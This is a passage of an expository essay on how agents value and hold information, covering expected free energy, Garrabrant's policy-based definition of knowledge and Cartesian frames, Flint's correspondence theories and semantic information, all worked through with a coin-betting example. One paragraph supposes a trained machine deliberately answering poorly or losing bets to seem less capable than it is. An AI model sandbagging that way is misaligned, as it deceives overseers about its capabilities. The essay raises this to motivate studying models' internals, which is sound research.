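The term $-\log_2 p(o)$ is the surprise of the observation. Since the divergence is never negative, $F$ is at least as large as the surprise, and equals it when $Q$ is the Bayesian posterior. If the sensor reports heads on the first look, the surprise is 1 bit. An agent that kept its credences at 0.5 would have a free energy of 1.74 bits, while one that updated to 0.9 would have a free energy of 1 bit.

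This covers beliefs about an observation the agent has already made. To choose an action $a$, the agent minimises the expected free energy, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, split into two terms:

$$G(a) = -\sum_o Q(o \mid a)\log_2\tilde p(o) \;-\; \sum_o Q(o \mid a)\,D\big(Q(x \mid o)\,\|\,Q(x \mid a)\big)$$

The distribution $\tilde p$ assigns higher probability to outcomes that the agent prefers more. The sum with $\tilde p$ is the pragmatic term, which is small when the action is likely to lead to preferred outcomes. The sum with the divergence is the epistemic term, which is the expected information gain about the hidden state. It has a minus sign, so minimising $G$ means seeking information.

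To apply this to the coin, let $\tilde p$ give a win $2^c$ times the probability of any other result. Apart from a constant that is the same for every action, $-G$ is then 0.531 for the first LOOK and $0.5c$ for a BET. An agent that plans one step ahead bets immediately and never looks if $c = 2$, looks once and then always bets if $c = 1$, and looks until one side leads by two reports if $c = 0.1$. Planning further ahead can make it look more. With $c = 2$ and two rounds to go, looking and then betting scores $0.531 + 1.8 = 2.33$, while betting twice scores 2, so the agent looks first even though it would win more on average by betting twice.

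The epistemic term has no effect when the hidden state changes linearly and all the noise is Gaussian and constant, because every action then provides the same expected information. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that the term can matter again if the observation noise depends on the state, since the agent can then move to where its observations are less noisy.

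### Whether curiosity follows from free energy

Other theories add a reward for information because exploring is useful. Supporters of active inference claim that theirs does not need to, because curiosity follows from the same principle as perception. They argue that an organism minimises free energy in everything it does, so it must expect its future actions to minimise free energy too. Since it doesn't know what it will observe, it must minimise the expected value of free energy. Friston's monograph, *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), presents expected free energy as an upper bound on the surprise of a future state, just as variational free energy is an upper bound on present surprise.

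Millidge and colleagues accept that agents might minimise free energy into the future, but deny that this leads to $G$. They take the formula for variational free energy, keep its terms and average over future observations. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, is:

$$\text{FEF}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 Q(x \mid o) - \log_2 \tilde p(o,x)\big] \qquad G(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 Q(x \mid a) - \log_2 \tilde p(o,x)\big]$$

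The formulas differ only in that $G$ uses the agent's credences before the observation and FEF uses its credences after it, so $G$ equals FEF minus the expected information gain. On this account, expected free energy contains an epistemic term because researchers built it into the definition. Millidge and colleagues also show that $G$ is normally a lower bound on the expected surprise of future observations under the preferred distribution, so minimising $G$ may widen the gap between them without reducing the surprise.

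They also argue that an agent minimising FEF would avoid information. Variational free energy does include a penalty for changing beliefs, which accounts for 0.531 of the 1 bit in the coin example. But whether FEF penalises information depends on how preferences enter the joint distribution $\tilde p(o,x)$. If they change the probability of observations given a state, FEF penalises information. If they enter as in the two-term formula for $G$, the information terms in FEF cancel and only the pragmatic term remains. FEF does not reward information in either case, so the objection does not depend on the claim that the agent would avoid information.

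Millidge and colleagues propose replacing $G$ with the divergence of the agent's predicted future from its desired future. This divergence has the same epistemic term and, unlike $G$, reduces to variational free energy once the observation is known. However, it also rewards unpredictable observations, which they describe as an additional exploratory term. An agent with no preferences among outcomes minimises the divergence by maximising the entropy of its observations, so it WATCHes the screen, as the Shannon agent does.

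Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, found a way to get $G$ from ordinary variational free energy. They leave the formula alone and add "epistemic priors" to the agent's model. One of these makes an observation and state more probable in advance the more they would teach the agent about the model's unknown parameters $\theta$:

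$$\tilde p(o,x) \propto \exp D\big(q(\theta \mid o,x)\,\|\,q(\theta \mid x)\big)$$

Of the other two priors, one favours plans that leave many states possible, and the other favours states that produce predictable observations. With all three priors, the variational free energy is the sum of the expected value of $G$, a penalty for departing from the original model, and a constant. In a maze where a cue reveals which of two arms contains the reward, the priors were enough to make the agent seek information. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) gives an algorithm for a version of this result, and *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends it to models with several groups of unknown parameters.

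This shows that one method of calculation can handle both perception and curious planning, which is useful for building agents. But the added priors explicitly contain the information gain, so this does not really answer the objection. An agent without those priors would minimise free energy just as consistently without being curious.

Expected free energy can also be defended without the derivation. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents it as combining Bayesian decision theory with Lindley's approach to choosing experiments. This describes the two terms fairly but leaves open how to trade them off. If $G$ followed from a single principle, that principle would also fix the exchange rate at one bit of information for one bit of preference. Without such a derivation, the weight on information needs some other justification.

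### How much weight to give information

Several papers from 2026 treat this weight as something to choose or adjust. In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) score each possible query by multiplying its expected information gain by $\beta_t$ and subtracting its expected regret. To set $\beta_t$, they take a chosen quantile of the ratio of expected regret to information gain across the queries that are informative at all. They multiply this by the fraction of the initial uncertainty that remains, so the agent gives less weight to information as it learns.

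They tested this schedule on tasks such as locating the source of a chemical plume to send a response team there. The best fixed weight was 0.1 for locating a source, 0 when errors in some places were more serious, and 5 for deciding which sources to repair. The adaptive weight reduced expected decision losses by up to 39% compared with a method based only on the immediate benefit. It was also less sensitive to its settings than a fixed weight, although a strong fixed weight did best in the repair task. In a search for active drug molecules, the adaptive method found 9.75 new structural families on average, compared with 2 for a greedy search. Information-directed sampling found more active molecules in total, but from fewer families.

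A theoretical paper by the same researchers, *Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026), gives conditions under which this kind of rule works. The main one, "sufficient curiosity", requires that

$$\beta_t \geq \min_a \frac{\text{expected penalty of } a}{\text{expected information gain of } a}$$

At least one action then has a score of zero or more, so the action the agent chooses does too. Its expected penalty is therefore at most $\beta_t$ times its information gain. As in Russo and Van Roy's proof, the total information is limited, which limits the total penalty. Suppose also that the prior has finite entropy $H_0$ and that wrong hypotheses predict a penalty at least $A$ higher on average than the true one does. The expected credence in wrong hypotheses then falls to $\varepsilon$ or below within about $\beta_{\max} H_0/(A\varepsilon)$ steps, where $\beta_{\max}$ is the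 largest weight used.

A second theorem bounds the regret of an agent searching for the best point of an unknown function. It requires that regret vary smoothly with the outcome and that the agent's estimates of regret be close to the true values. The bound grows with $\beta_{\max}$ and the total error in those estimates.

These conditions exclude a case as simple as the coin. A LOOK has a penalty of 1 and provides less information as the agent grows more certain. The required weight is 1.9 at the start, 4.7 after one report and 33 once one side leads by two. With such weights, a LOOK always scores at least zero and a BET scores below zero, so the agent looks forever and never bets. The learning theorem guarantees nothing here because looking has the same penalty whichever side is up, which makes $A$ zero. The regret theorem is meant for problems where the actions that earn reward also provide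 information.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, show that problems can arise even when earning and learning go together. They study environments with finitely many states and actions and repeated episodes of fixed length. After an agent tries an action $N$ times, the error in its estimate of the action's value is typically of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the information from another try is of order $1/N$. After 10,000 tries, these are about 1/100 and 1/10,000. An agent with a fixed weight on information can therefore lose interest in an action while still seriously underestimating its value. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this gives standard active inference agents linear regret in some environments.

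Their remedy is to use the square root of the information gain, multiplied by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor. If the agent's grouping of states loses nothing relevant, regret then grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms. For a fixed reward function, this guarantee is no better than that of Bayes-UCBVI, an existing method that explores according to its uncertainty about rewards. Active inference can perform better in practice than worst-case theorems indicate. *Active Inference with People* (2026), for example, notes that agents which plan only one step ahead are generally suboptimal on regret but can beat standard methods in some problems.

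### What the designer must supply

Both rules need a prior over environments and a model of what actions reveal. Information-directed sampling also needs a reward function and a learning target, which by default is the best action. Expected free energy needs a distribution over preferred outcomes. A designer can turn rewards into such a distribution by making each outcome's probability proportional to an exponential of its reward, as with the factor $2^c$ for winning a bet.

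Converting rewards into preferences for expected free energy requires choosing a scale, which information-directed sampling does not require. Doubling every reward multiplies every option's information ratio by four, so the same option still has the lowest ratio. In expected free energy, doubling the rewards doubles $c$, and the coin agent might switch from looking first to never looking. The distribution of preferences therefore determines how much reward a bit is worth as well as which outcomes are better. This makes information-directed sampling easier to specify, though squaring the regret is also a choice, one that suits the proof of the bound.

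Expected free energy normally values information about all hidden states and parameters, whether or not they affect the agent's rewards. Kandemir and Çelikok describe an agent that is still learning which observations each of its internal states can produce. It may prefer a worse action because that action keeps producing new observations, and its regret grows linearly as long as there are enough new observations. The designer can prevent this by choosing a narrower target, as Li and colleagues do in *Pragmatic Curiosity*.

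A narrow target is less attractive if the goal may change or the agent does not fully know it. *Pragmatic Curiosity* includes a version that learns its goal by asking which of two outcomes somebody prefers, and counts information about both those preferences and the world. Kandemir and Çelikok consider a harder case, in which an adversary chooses a new reward function for each episode after seeing the agent's data. Bayes-UCBVI can then have nearly linear regret, because its uncertainty estimates are reliable for any fixed reward function but not for one chosen to exploit their errors. The agent that uses the square root of information gain keeps its $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee, because it measures uncertainty about the environment independently of any reward. However, its bound is larger and grows faster with the number of states.

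## Knowledge as the ability to act on a fact

Information-directed sampling and expected free energy both start from an agent's credences. Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined knowledge without them in *Knowledge is Freedom*, posted online by February 2018. Under his definition, an agent knows a fact if it is free to let its behaviour depend on that fact. Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle shows that some actions require knowledge, whereas Garrabrant defines knowledge by what the agent could do.

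### Closure under conditional policies

Let $E$ be the set of environments the agent might be in and $A$ the set of its actions. A policy is a function $p: E \to A$ that fixes the agent's action in each environment. An agent that cannot tell environments apart can follow only some policies, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies it can follow. The definition represents the agent's observations only through $\Pi$, so giving the agent a sensor adds policies to $\Pi$.

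A fact is a question about the environment with a definite answer. $F$ is the set of possible answers, and the function $\phi: E \to F$ gives the right answer in each environment. To form a conditional policy, choose a policy $c(f)$ from $\Pi$ for each answer $f$. Then:

$$p_c(e) = c(\phi(e))(e)$$

In words, find the answer that is right in environment $e$, take the policy chosen for that answer, and do what it does in $e$. This works like an "if" statement in a computer program. The agent knows the fact if and only if every policy formed this way is one it could follow:

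$$p_c \in \Pi \text{ for every } c: F \to \Pi$$

Suppose the coin agent only has its bet left to make. There are two environments, one for each side, and four policies:

| Policy | Bet if the coin is heads | Bet if the coin is tails | Available without looking | Available after a perfect look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Heads | Heads | Yes | Yes |
| Always tails | Tails | Tails | Yes | Yes |
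| The side that is up | Heads | Tails | No | Yes |
| The side that is down | Tails | Heads | No | Yes |

Without looking, the agent can follow only the first two policies. The combination "if the coin is heads, follow 'always heads', and otherwise follow 'always tails'" is the third policy, which the agent can't follow, so it does not know the side. After a perfect look, it can follow all four. These are the only ways to bet, so the agent can follow every combination of them and therefore knows the side.

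The definition requires neither belief nor justification, but it often agrees with the definition based on local states. If an agent has at least two actions and could follow every policy that depends only on its local state, then under this definition it knows a fact exactly when its local state always determines the answer. An agent that has WATCHed the screen knows the number, because it can bet one way on 11 and another way on 12. The problem of logical omniscience also remains, because a fact with the same answer in every environment never requires a new policy.

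### Why an agent cannot know its own action

The result is different when the fact is about the agent itself. Suppose the agent is part of its environment, so that each environment $e$ also settles which action the agent takes. Call this action $\text{act}(e)$. Suppose also that the agent could always take action $a$ or always take action $b$. Garrabrant's proof that it does not know its own action goes as follows:

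1. If the agent knew its action, it could follow any conditional policy based on it.
2. One of these is "if you take $a$, follow 'always $b$', and otherwise follow 'always $a$'".
3. In an environment where the agent followed this policy and took $a$, the policy would require it to take $b$.
4. In an environment where it followed the policy and took anything else, the policy would require it to take $a$.
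5. No agent can follow such a policy, so $\Pi$ is not closed and the agent does not know its action.

For the coin agent, the impossible policy is to bet on heads if and only if it does not bet on heads. Garrabrant's conclusion is about an agent that still has a choice, so it can hold even though people usually know what they are doing. In the discussion under the post, he connects it to the intuition that if you know what you will do, you have already decided. The proof doesn't rule out an agent knowing what it did a moment ago, and it leaves open what a machine can know about its own code.

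### Partial knowledge and learning

An agent can fall short of knowing a fact in several ways, and each gives $\Pi$ a different structure. In the simplest case, the agent knows only a coarser fact, such as whether the number on the screen is odd or even. It can then bet differently when the number is 11 than when it is 12, but not when it is 11 than when it is 13.

The noisy sensor gives the agent an unreliable proxy. There are four environments, one for each combination of side and report, and after a LOOK the agent could follow any of the four policies that depend only on the report. It therefore knows the report. It does not know the side, because "bet on the side that is up" is not one of these policies, although betting on the reported side wins nine times in ten. The chime, which sometimes sounds for heads and never for tails, is a proxy that never misleads the agent. The agent either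 learns that the coin is heads or does not learn the side, and it knows which has happened.

An agent may also learn a fact too late for some of its decisions. Suppose it must choose a large or a small stake, then sees the coin, then bets. It can combine "large stake, bet heads" with "large stake, bet tails" depending on which side it sees, but it cannot combine "large stake, bet heads" with "small stake, bet tails", because it would need to know the side when choosing the stake. Its set of policies is closed only under combinations of policies that agree on the first action. A single set of policies can therefore describe an agent that learns over time, including what it will learn later.

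Finally, the agent may have to use an action to learn a fact. Suppose it can either LOOK with a perfect sensor or WATCH the screen before it bets. If it ignores the numbers on the screen, it has six policies, four that begin with LOOK and two that begin with WATCH. It can combine policies according to the side only if they all begin with LOOK. This describes what the agent could learn, but whether it has a reason to LOOK depends on its payoffs.

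Giving an agent more options can reduce what it knows. Suppose an agent has time to look at either of two coins, but not both, before it bets on heads or tails. It has six policies: two constant ones, two that depend on the first coin and two that depend on the second. It cannot follow "if the first coin is heads, match the second coin, and otherwise bet tails", because that requires looking at both, so it knows neither coin. A second agent that can look only at the first coin has just four of these policies, but they are closed under choosing between policies based on that coin, so it knows the first coin. This is awkward, because the first agent can do everything the second can. Garrabrant points out this consequence, using an agent that has time to work out only one of two facts.

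### What an agent "could" do

The definition depends on which policies the agent *could* follow, and Garrabrant admits that he is confused about the word "could". Its meaning affects whether Albert, who gives the right date while thinking that he is guessing, knows the date. If he learned the date at school, his answer would probably have been different had the date been different. In that sense, he could bet on the right year, or on the year after it, so he knows the date. But if "could" covers only what he might be willing to do, he may not know it, since he doesn't trust his answer.

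The problem is worse for machines. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models treat an agent as separate from its environment, whereas real agents are part of it. An agent that is a deterministic program does exactly one thing in each environment, so there may be only one policy that it could, in a strict sense, follow.

Under this definition, an agent with only one policy knows everything. Any conditional policy it forms is the policy it already has, so its set of policies is closed whatever the fact. A thermostat that must close its switch below 18 degrees therefore counts as knowing whether it is raining in Lima. A commenter on the post suggested requiring the agent to be able to demonstrate its knowledge. For any two answers $f_1$ and $f_2$, some policy in $\Pi$ would have to act differently in some environment $e_1$ with answer $f_1$ than in some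 environment $e_2$ with answer $f_2$.

This excludes an agent that can only ever bet on heads, but not the thermostat. The thermostat passes the test because it acts differently in an environment where the room is cold and it is raining in Lima than in one where the room is warm and Lima is dry. A stronger requirement would be that the agent can always choose between at least two actions, which Garrabrant already assumes in his proof and his examples of partial knowledge. The thermostat does not meet this requirement, because it cannot keep its switch open in a cold room.

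Under this definition, an agent can also lose knowledge by making a commitment. Suppose the agent has looked at the coin and promises never to follow "bet on the side that is down". It still has the other three policies, but combining "always tails" if the coin is heads with "always heads" if it is tails gives the policy it has given up, so it no longer knows the side. If it then gives up "always tails" as well, the two remaining policies are closed under such combinations and it knows the side again. Garrabrant finds this loss of knowledge weird, though he notes that ordinary commitments of the form "if you do X, I will do Y" do not cause it. A natural reply is that a promise changes what the agent is willing to do, not what it could do. That seems right for people, but it is hard to apply to a program that will certainly keep its promise.

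Garrabrant suggests in the comments that an agent could do whatever some underlying proof process has not ruled out. This fits his result about the agent's own action, since having several possible actions would then mean not having proved which one it will take. But it also seems to let an agent count as knowing one thing because it is ignorant of another. An agent that has not discovered that its sensor is broken could not rule out betting on the side that is up, so it might meet the definition without being able to find out which side is up.

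### Probability and the order of explanation

Garrabrant had no account of how his definition relates to probability or proof. In the noisy sensor example, the agent has the same four policies whether the sensor is right 90% or 51% of the time, so the definition cannot distinguish a good proxy from a nearly useless one.

Adding credences and payoffs solves part of the problem. If an agent knows a fact, it can use the best policy for each answer separately, because closure guarantees that it could follow the combination. With finitely many environments and payoffs $U$ that depend only on the action and the environment:

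$$\max_{p \in \Pi} \sum_e P(e)\,U(p(e),e) = \sum_f \max_{p \in \Pi} \sum_{e:\,\phi(e)=f} P(e)\,U(p(e),e)$$

This is the reasoning behind Good's theorem, with closure in place of an observation. The calculation also gives the correct value, 0.9, for the noisy sensor. But the account doesn't supply the credences, and it still treats knowledge as all or nothing.

The definition is also hard to apply to knowledge about knowledge. With two environments and two actions, there are four policies and 16 sets of policies that the agent might have. A question about which set it has could need up to 16 answers, but two environments allow only two. Garrabrant suggests restricting the possible sets from the start. Until someone does that, it is hard even to state axiom 4, the principle that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it.

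Given these problems, one commenter asked why anyone would define knowledge in terms of decisions. Garrabrant replied that the theory of decisions should come before the theory of knowledge, or at least develop alongside it. Suppose you could do magic if and only if you believed you could. You should then believe it, but for a practical reason. Garrabrant added that an agent has to decide what to think about, so its decisions affect what it comes to know. The commenter objected that decision theory is meant for cases where the world responds to what you decide. If the world could also respond to your internal state, it could give bad results to any method of deciding, so no method would be best. This is a good reply to the magic example, but it does not affect the point about choosing what to think about, which applies to any agent with limited time.

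### Observing and controlling

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) restated the idea more generally. A Cartesian frame consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of possible environments, and a function that gives the world $a \cdot e$ resulting from option $a$ in environment $e$. The options can be whole policies. We can write a frame as a matrix with a row for each option and a column for each environment. The table of bets becomes a frame if each entry stands for a world, such as the one where the coin is heads and the agent bets tails.

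Let $S$ be the set of worlds with some property. The agent can observe $S$ if for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it has an option $a$ such that, for every $e$:

$$a \cdot e = \begin{cases} a_0 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \in S \\ a_1 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \notin S \end{cases}$$

This is again closure under conditional policies, but the condition now applies to the resulting world. The agent can control $S$ if one of its options leads to a world in $S$ in every environment, and another leads to a world outside $S$ in every environment.

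| Property | Without looking | After a perfect look |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is heads | Neither | Observable |
| The agent bets on heads | Controllable | Controllable |
| The agent wins | Neither | Controllable |

No property in the table is both observable and controllable, and Garrabrant proves this for every frame with at least one environment. Suppose that $S$ is observable, but that in some environment $e$ the option $a_0$ leads outside $S$ and $a_1$ leads into it. Take the option $a$ from the definition. If $a \cdot e$ is in $S$, it equals $a_0 \cdot e$, which is not in $S$. If it is outside $S$, it equals $a_1 \cdot e$, which is in $S$. Both are contradictions, so the agent's choice cannot affect whether an observable property holds. A controllable property depends on the agent's choice in every environment, so it cannot also be observable. The earlier proof about the agent's own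 action uses the same reasoning. Garrabrant also shows that if an agent can both observe a property and ensure it, the property holds in every world of the frame.

The theorem seems to conflict with ordinary cases, since an agent that places the coin heads up controls the side and surely knows it afterwards. *Time in Cartesian Frames* handles such cases by treating the agent as a sequence of agents, where earlier moves become part of the environment of later agents. Later agents in the sequence can control less and observe more. While placing the coin, the agent controls the side but can't observe it. By the time it bets, it can observe the side but no longer control it.

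*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) shows that observation also lets us split an agent in two. In the coin example, one part is promised that the coin is heads and chooses a bet, and the other is promised that it is tails and chooses a bet. Each part has two options, and the four pairs of choices are the four policies of the agent that has looked at the coin.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) takes an agent's free choice among its options as its starting point and does not explain what "could" means. It treats an agent that has made a commitment as a subagent of its earlier self with fewer options, but the agent that promised not to bet on the side that is down still can't observe which side is down. The problem of having too few options also remains. In one of Garrabrant's examples, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, but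 in one possible environment a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Under the definition, the agent can observe whether the meteor struck, because it has no influence over the world if the meteor strikes.

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends frames to many agents and adds a probabilistic version of control. Modeling the noisy sensor would require a probabilistic version of observation. Garrabrant's next framework, finite factored sets, is meant to model how choices and guesses depend on each other without taking belief or agency as basic, according to the AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021).

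## Knowledge in a physical system with no agent marked out

A Cartesian frame divides the world into an agent's options and its possible environments. Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, asks what knowledge is without that division. Suppose someone shows you a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, points to one region of it, and says knowledge is accumulating there. You can examine the physical state of everything in the container, but you don't know which parts are agents or computers, or how they might encode what they know. The problem is to say what would make the claim true.

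Flint wants to be able to detect what trained machines have come to understand. Machine learning finds policies by large-scale search, and the people who run the search know relatively little about how those policies work internally. The search might produce a robot vacuum cleaner that has built up a sophisticated model of human psychology, which its owner might want to switch off. Asking the machine questions or offering it bets might not reveal what it understands, because a machine that understood its own training might give poor answers, or lose money on purpose, to seem less capable than it was. Flint therefore wants a definition of knowledge that applies to the machine's internals. The definition should cover anything that exerts goal-directed influence over the future, without treating "agent" or "computer" as a basic concept. It does not have to provide a practical test.

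### Resemblance and shared information

Flint considers four definitions and rejects all of them. The simplest is that knowledge accumulates in a region as the region comes to resemble the rest of the system. For example, a sheet of paper comes to look like a coastline as a cartographer draws on it. But the same map in a computer's memory is a string of zeros and ones that looks nothing like a coastline, and examining the memory at a single moment would not reveal what it represents.

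Mutual information avoids this problem because it does not depend on the encoding. Measuring it requires many runs of the same system. Suppose a computer in the container has a camera and a program that finds an object and records its location. If we simulate the container many times with the object in different places, the computer's final state will vary with the object's location. The mutual information between the computer's state and the object's location rises during the search, and we can measure the increase without knowing that the region contains a computer.

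But the light that reaches the camera also reaches the computer's case, where it excites electrons and breaks chemical bonds. These changes also depend on the object's location, so the case may hold as much information about the location as the memory does. Flint makes the same point about a rock orbiting the Earth, which picks up traces of human affairs from the light that hits it.

A commenter objected that the marks on the case are informative only to someone who knows what else affected it. Suppose light from the hidden coin leaves a mark of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, but some stray influence reverses the mark half the time. The mark alone has zero mutual information with the coin's side, but it gives 1 bit to someone who also knows whether the stray influence was present. To model this, the simulations would have to vary the other light in the container from run to run, as well as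 the object's location. The marks on the case might then be mostly noise.

This helps, but it fully works only if the stray influences hide the signal perfectly. If they reverse each mark with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, one mark still provides 0.029 bits. If the reversals are also independent, the majority of 1,000 marks will almost always give the right side, and a computer case has room for far more than 1,000 marks. The result also depends on which influences the person running the simulations varies, just as a thermostat's knowledge depended on which runs the analyst included.

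Another commenter suggested measuring less precisely. A coarser measurement would miss the information in the case, which depends on very subtle differences, but it would still pick up the contents of the memory.

### Records and actions

Flint's next definition also leaves out fine detail, but the system's own behaviour determines which details are left out. It requires what he calls a digital abstraction layer, a way of grouping detailed physical states into high-level states so that each high-level state is enough to predict the next. The ones and zeros in a computer are an example. Knowledge accumulates in a region if the region has such a layer and its high-level states share more and more information with the detailed state of the surroundings. This should exclude the case, whose scattered marks form no such layer.

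Flint points out that, by this definition, a computer that merely records everything it observes acquires more knowledge than a human who cannot recall the raw observations but can build models from them and act on those models.

In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint therefore tries to define knowledge by its effect on what a system does. His first example is a computer searching for a satellite, with only enough power to send it one message. At first, the computer has a reasonable chance of succeeding wherever the satellite is. As it makes observations, it commits to one position, and it would do badly if the satellite were anywhere else. On this view, knowledge makes a system's success depend more on the world being a particular way.

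This suggests a test in which we move the system to a different environment partway through its task and compare its performance there with how it would have performed had it started there. The more its performance suffers on average, the more knowledge it had accumulated. A go-kart that has planned for a right turn will handle a left turn badly if we swap the turns at the last moment. But a go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course will do no worse than usual. Adding a recorder to the second go-kart doesn't change the result, so the test works on the example where the previous definition failed.

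The test also works on the coin agent. If we turn the coin over after the agent LOOKs once with the noisy sensor, the agent's chance of winning the bet is 0.1, compared with 0.9 if the coin had been that way up from the start. An agent that only WATCHed the screen wins half the time in either case.

Flint's counterexample is a ship that sinks in a storm after its crew has drawn an accurate map of a coastline but before anyone has used the map. Nothing anyone does depends on the map, so by the test, there was no knowledge. But Flint thinks it is natural to say that the ship had knowledge, which was lost when it sank. He also worries about a vacuum cleaner that has a model of human psychology, whether or not it ever acts on that model.

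One reply is that the ship and the go-kart's recorder are in the same position, since anyone who inspected them would find an accurate map in one and accurate data in the other. In the comments under *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a reader argues that either both contain knowledge or neither does, and that the real difference is how much computation it takes to use them. The same reader suggests defining knowledge relative to a user. Under this definition, a parchment contains knowledge of the coastline for a navigator to the extent that she can adapt to the coastline by looking only at the parchment. Ten thousand hours of video from ships would also qualify, but to a lesser degree, because she would have to work through the footage first.

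That seems right about maps, but it requires identifying the navigator, and Flint wanted a definition that did not start with agents. Flint does not think simplicity can replace the navigator in such a definition. Marks on wood recording the moon's position over many nights are simpler than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics but much less useful as a guide to action.

Abram Demski replied to Flint that it might be better to start with a very basic definition of knowledge and build on it. On his most basic definition, an object knows about whatever it has mutual information with, so the rock does know about human affairs. Know-how is a separate notion, meaning an object's ability to take part successfully in some pattern. A screw, for example, "knows how" to fit a threaded hole of the right size. An object learns, relative to a goal, if experience tends to increase the range of situations in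 which it meets that goal. Information is accessible for a goal if it makes the object better at pursuing that goal. If something happens near you while you are asleep and its only effect on you is to rearrange your cells slightly, you have information about the event, but it is not accessible for any goal that matters to you.

Flint liked the approach, but answered that one would then have to explain what a goal is in physical terms.

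### Information that keeps a system in existence

One possible goal is continued existence, which makes sense for any physical system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, had already used this goal to define "semantic information" as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to maintain itself. To find it, they scramble some of the correlations between the system and its environment, leave everything else unchanged, and see how well the system still maintains itself.

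If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to have crumbled a year later, so whatever information a rock has about its own field makes almost no difference to it. Swapping hurricanes also makes little difference over an hour, provided that their new surroundings have a warm ocean and a cool atmosphere. But if we swap birds that remember where they have hidden their food, many will starve. The marks on the computer's case make almost no difference to the case, so this measure gives the answer Flint wanted for that example.

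The calculation starts with a probability distribution over the initial states $X_0$ of the system and $Y_0$ of the environment. It also needs a length of time $\tau$ and a viability function $V$, which measures how well the system exists at the end of that time. A function $\phi$ sorts the states of the environment into groups. Scrambling with $\phi$ gives the system only the information it had about the group:

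$$\hat p^{\,\phi}(x_0 \mid y_0) = p(x_0 \mid \phi(y_0))$$

If every state is in its own group, nothing changes. If all the states are in one group, all the information is lost. For each $\phi$, the system and environment then run forward by their usual dynamics. The viability value of the information is the difference that scrambling all of it makes:

$$\Delta V = V(\text{actual}) - V(\text{all scrambled})$$

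The amount of semantic information is the least that the system can keep without any change in its viability:

$$I_{\text{sem}} = \min_{\phi}\, I(X_0; \phi(Y_0)) \quad\text{such that}\quad V(\text{scrambled with } \phi) = V(\text{actual})$$

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with an agent in a row of five locations. It starts in the middle and knows which location contains food, which amounts to $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits of information. It can eat any food within one step, so it makes no difference to the agent which of the three middle locations contains the food. Treating those three as one leaves 1.37 bits of semantic information.

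This procedure covers information that the system has at the start. The same procedure can be applied to the transfer entropy to cover information that the system acquires later. The transfer entropy is how much knowing the environment's current state reduces uncertainty about the system's next state, once the system's own current state is known.

### A coin agent that must win to survive

Suppose the coin agent LOOKs once and WATCHes the screen once, storing the report and the number. It then BETs on the reported side and survives only if it wins. The environment is the coin and the screen, which still shows the number. Viability is the probability of survival.

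The agent has 0.531 bits about the coin and 4 bits about the number, or 4.531 bits in total. If we scramble the number alone, the agent still survives with probability 0.9. If we scramble the side as well, the probability falls to 0.5. The semantic information is therefore 0.531 bits. Its viability value is 0.4, the same as the value of one look in the original bet. The table compares this agent with some others.

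| What the agent stores, and how it bets | Total information (bits) | Semantic information (bits) | Survival | Survival with everything scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number; always bets on heads | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A report and the number; bets on the side reported | 4.531 | 0.531 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A report; bets against it | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Two reports; always follows the first | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

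The agent that bets against its report has as much semantic information as one that follows it, but the viability value is −0.4. Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard negative values as an advantage of their theory, because the theory can then describe a system that misrepresents its environment. That possibility also means that semantic information is not knowledge in the factive sense. An agent whose sensor somebody has secretly reversed would get the same figures.

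The last row shows a weakness. The agent never uses its second report, so that report should not be meaningful by the informal definition. But $\phi$ groups states of the environment, not parts of the agent's memory, so it cannot remove the second report's information about the side without also removing the first report's. All 0.742 bits therefore count as meaningful. Scrambling parts of the memory separately would fix this, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not claim that their way of intervening is the single best one.

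They use negative entropy as their viability function, rather than survival. They cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium could be arranged in about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ times as many ways as would make a living bacterium. A system that might be in any of a vast number of states is therefore probably not alive. In the coin example, suppose a surviving agent ends up in one particular state, while a dead one is equally likely to be in any of $2^{100}$. The agent with one report then has a final entropy of $0.469 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10.5$ bits. Scrambling its information raises this to $1 + 0.5 \times 100 = 51$ bits, so the information is worth about 40.5 bits of viability.

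Because viability is measured in bits, the benefit of information can be compared with the work needed to acquire it. By the laws of thermodynamics, acquiring a bit of information generally takes at least as much work as could reduce the system's entropy by one bit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore divide the viability value by the total information. This ratio is about 76 for an agent that stores only the report and about 9 for one that also stores the number, because the number adds 4 bits that don't help the agent.

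### A forager with a noisy sensor

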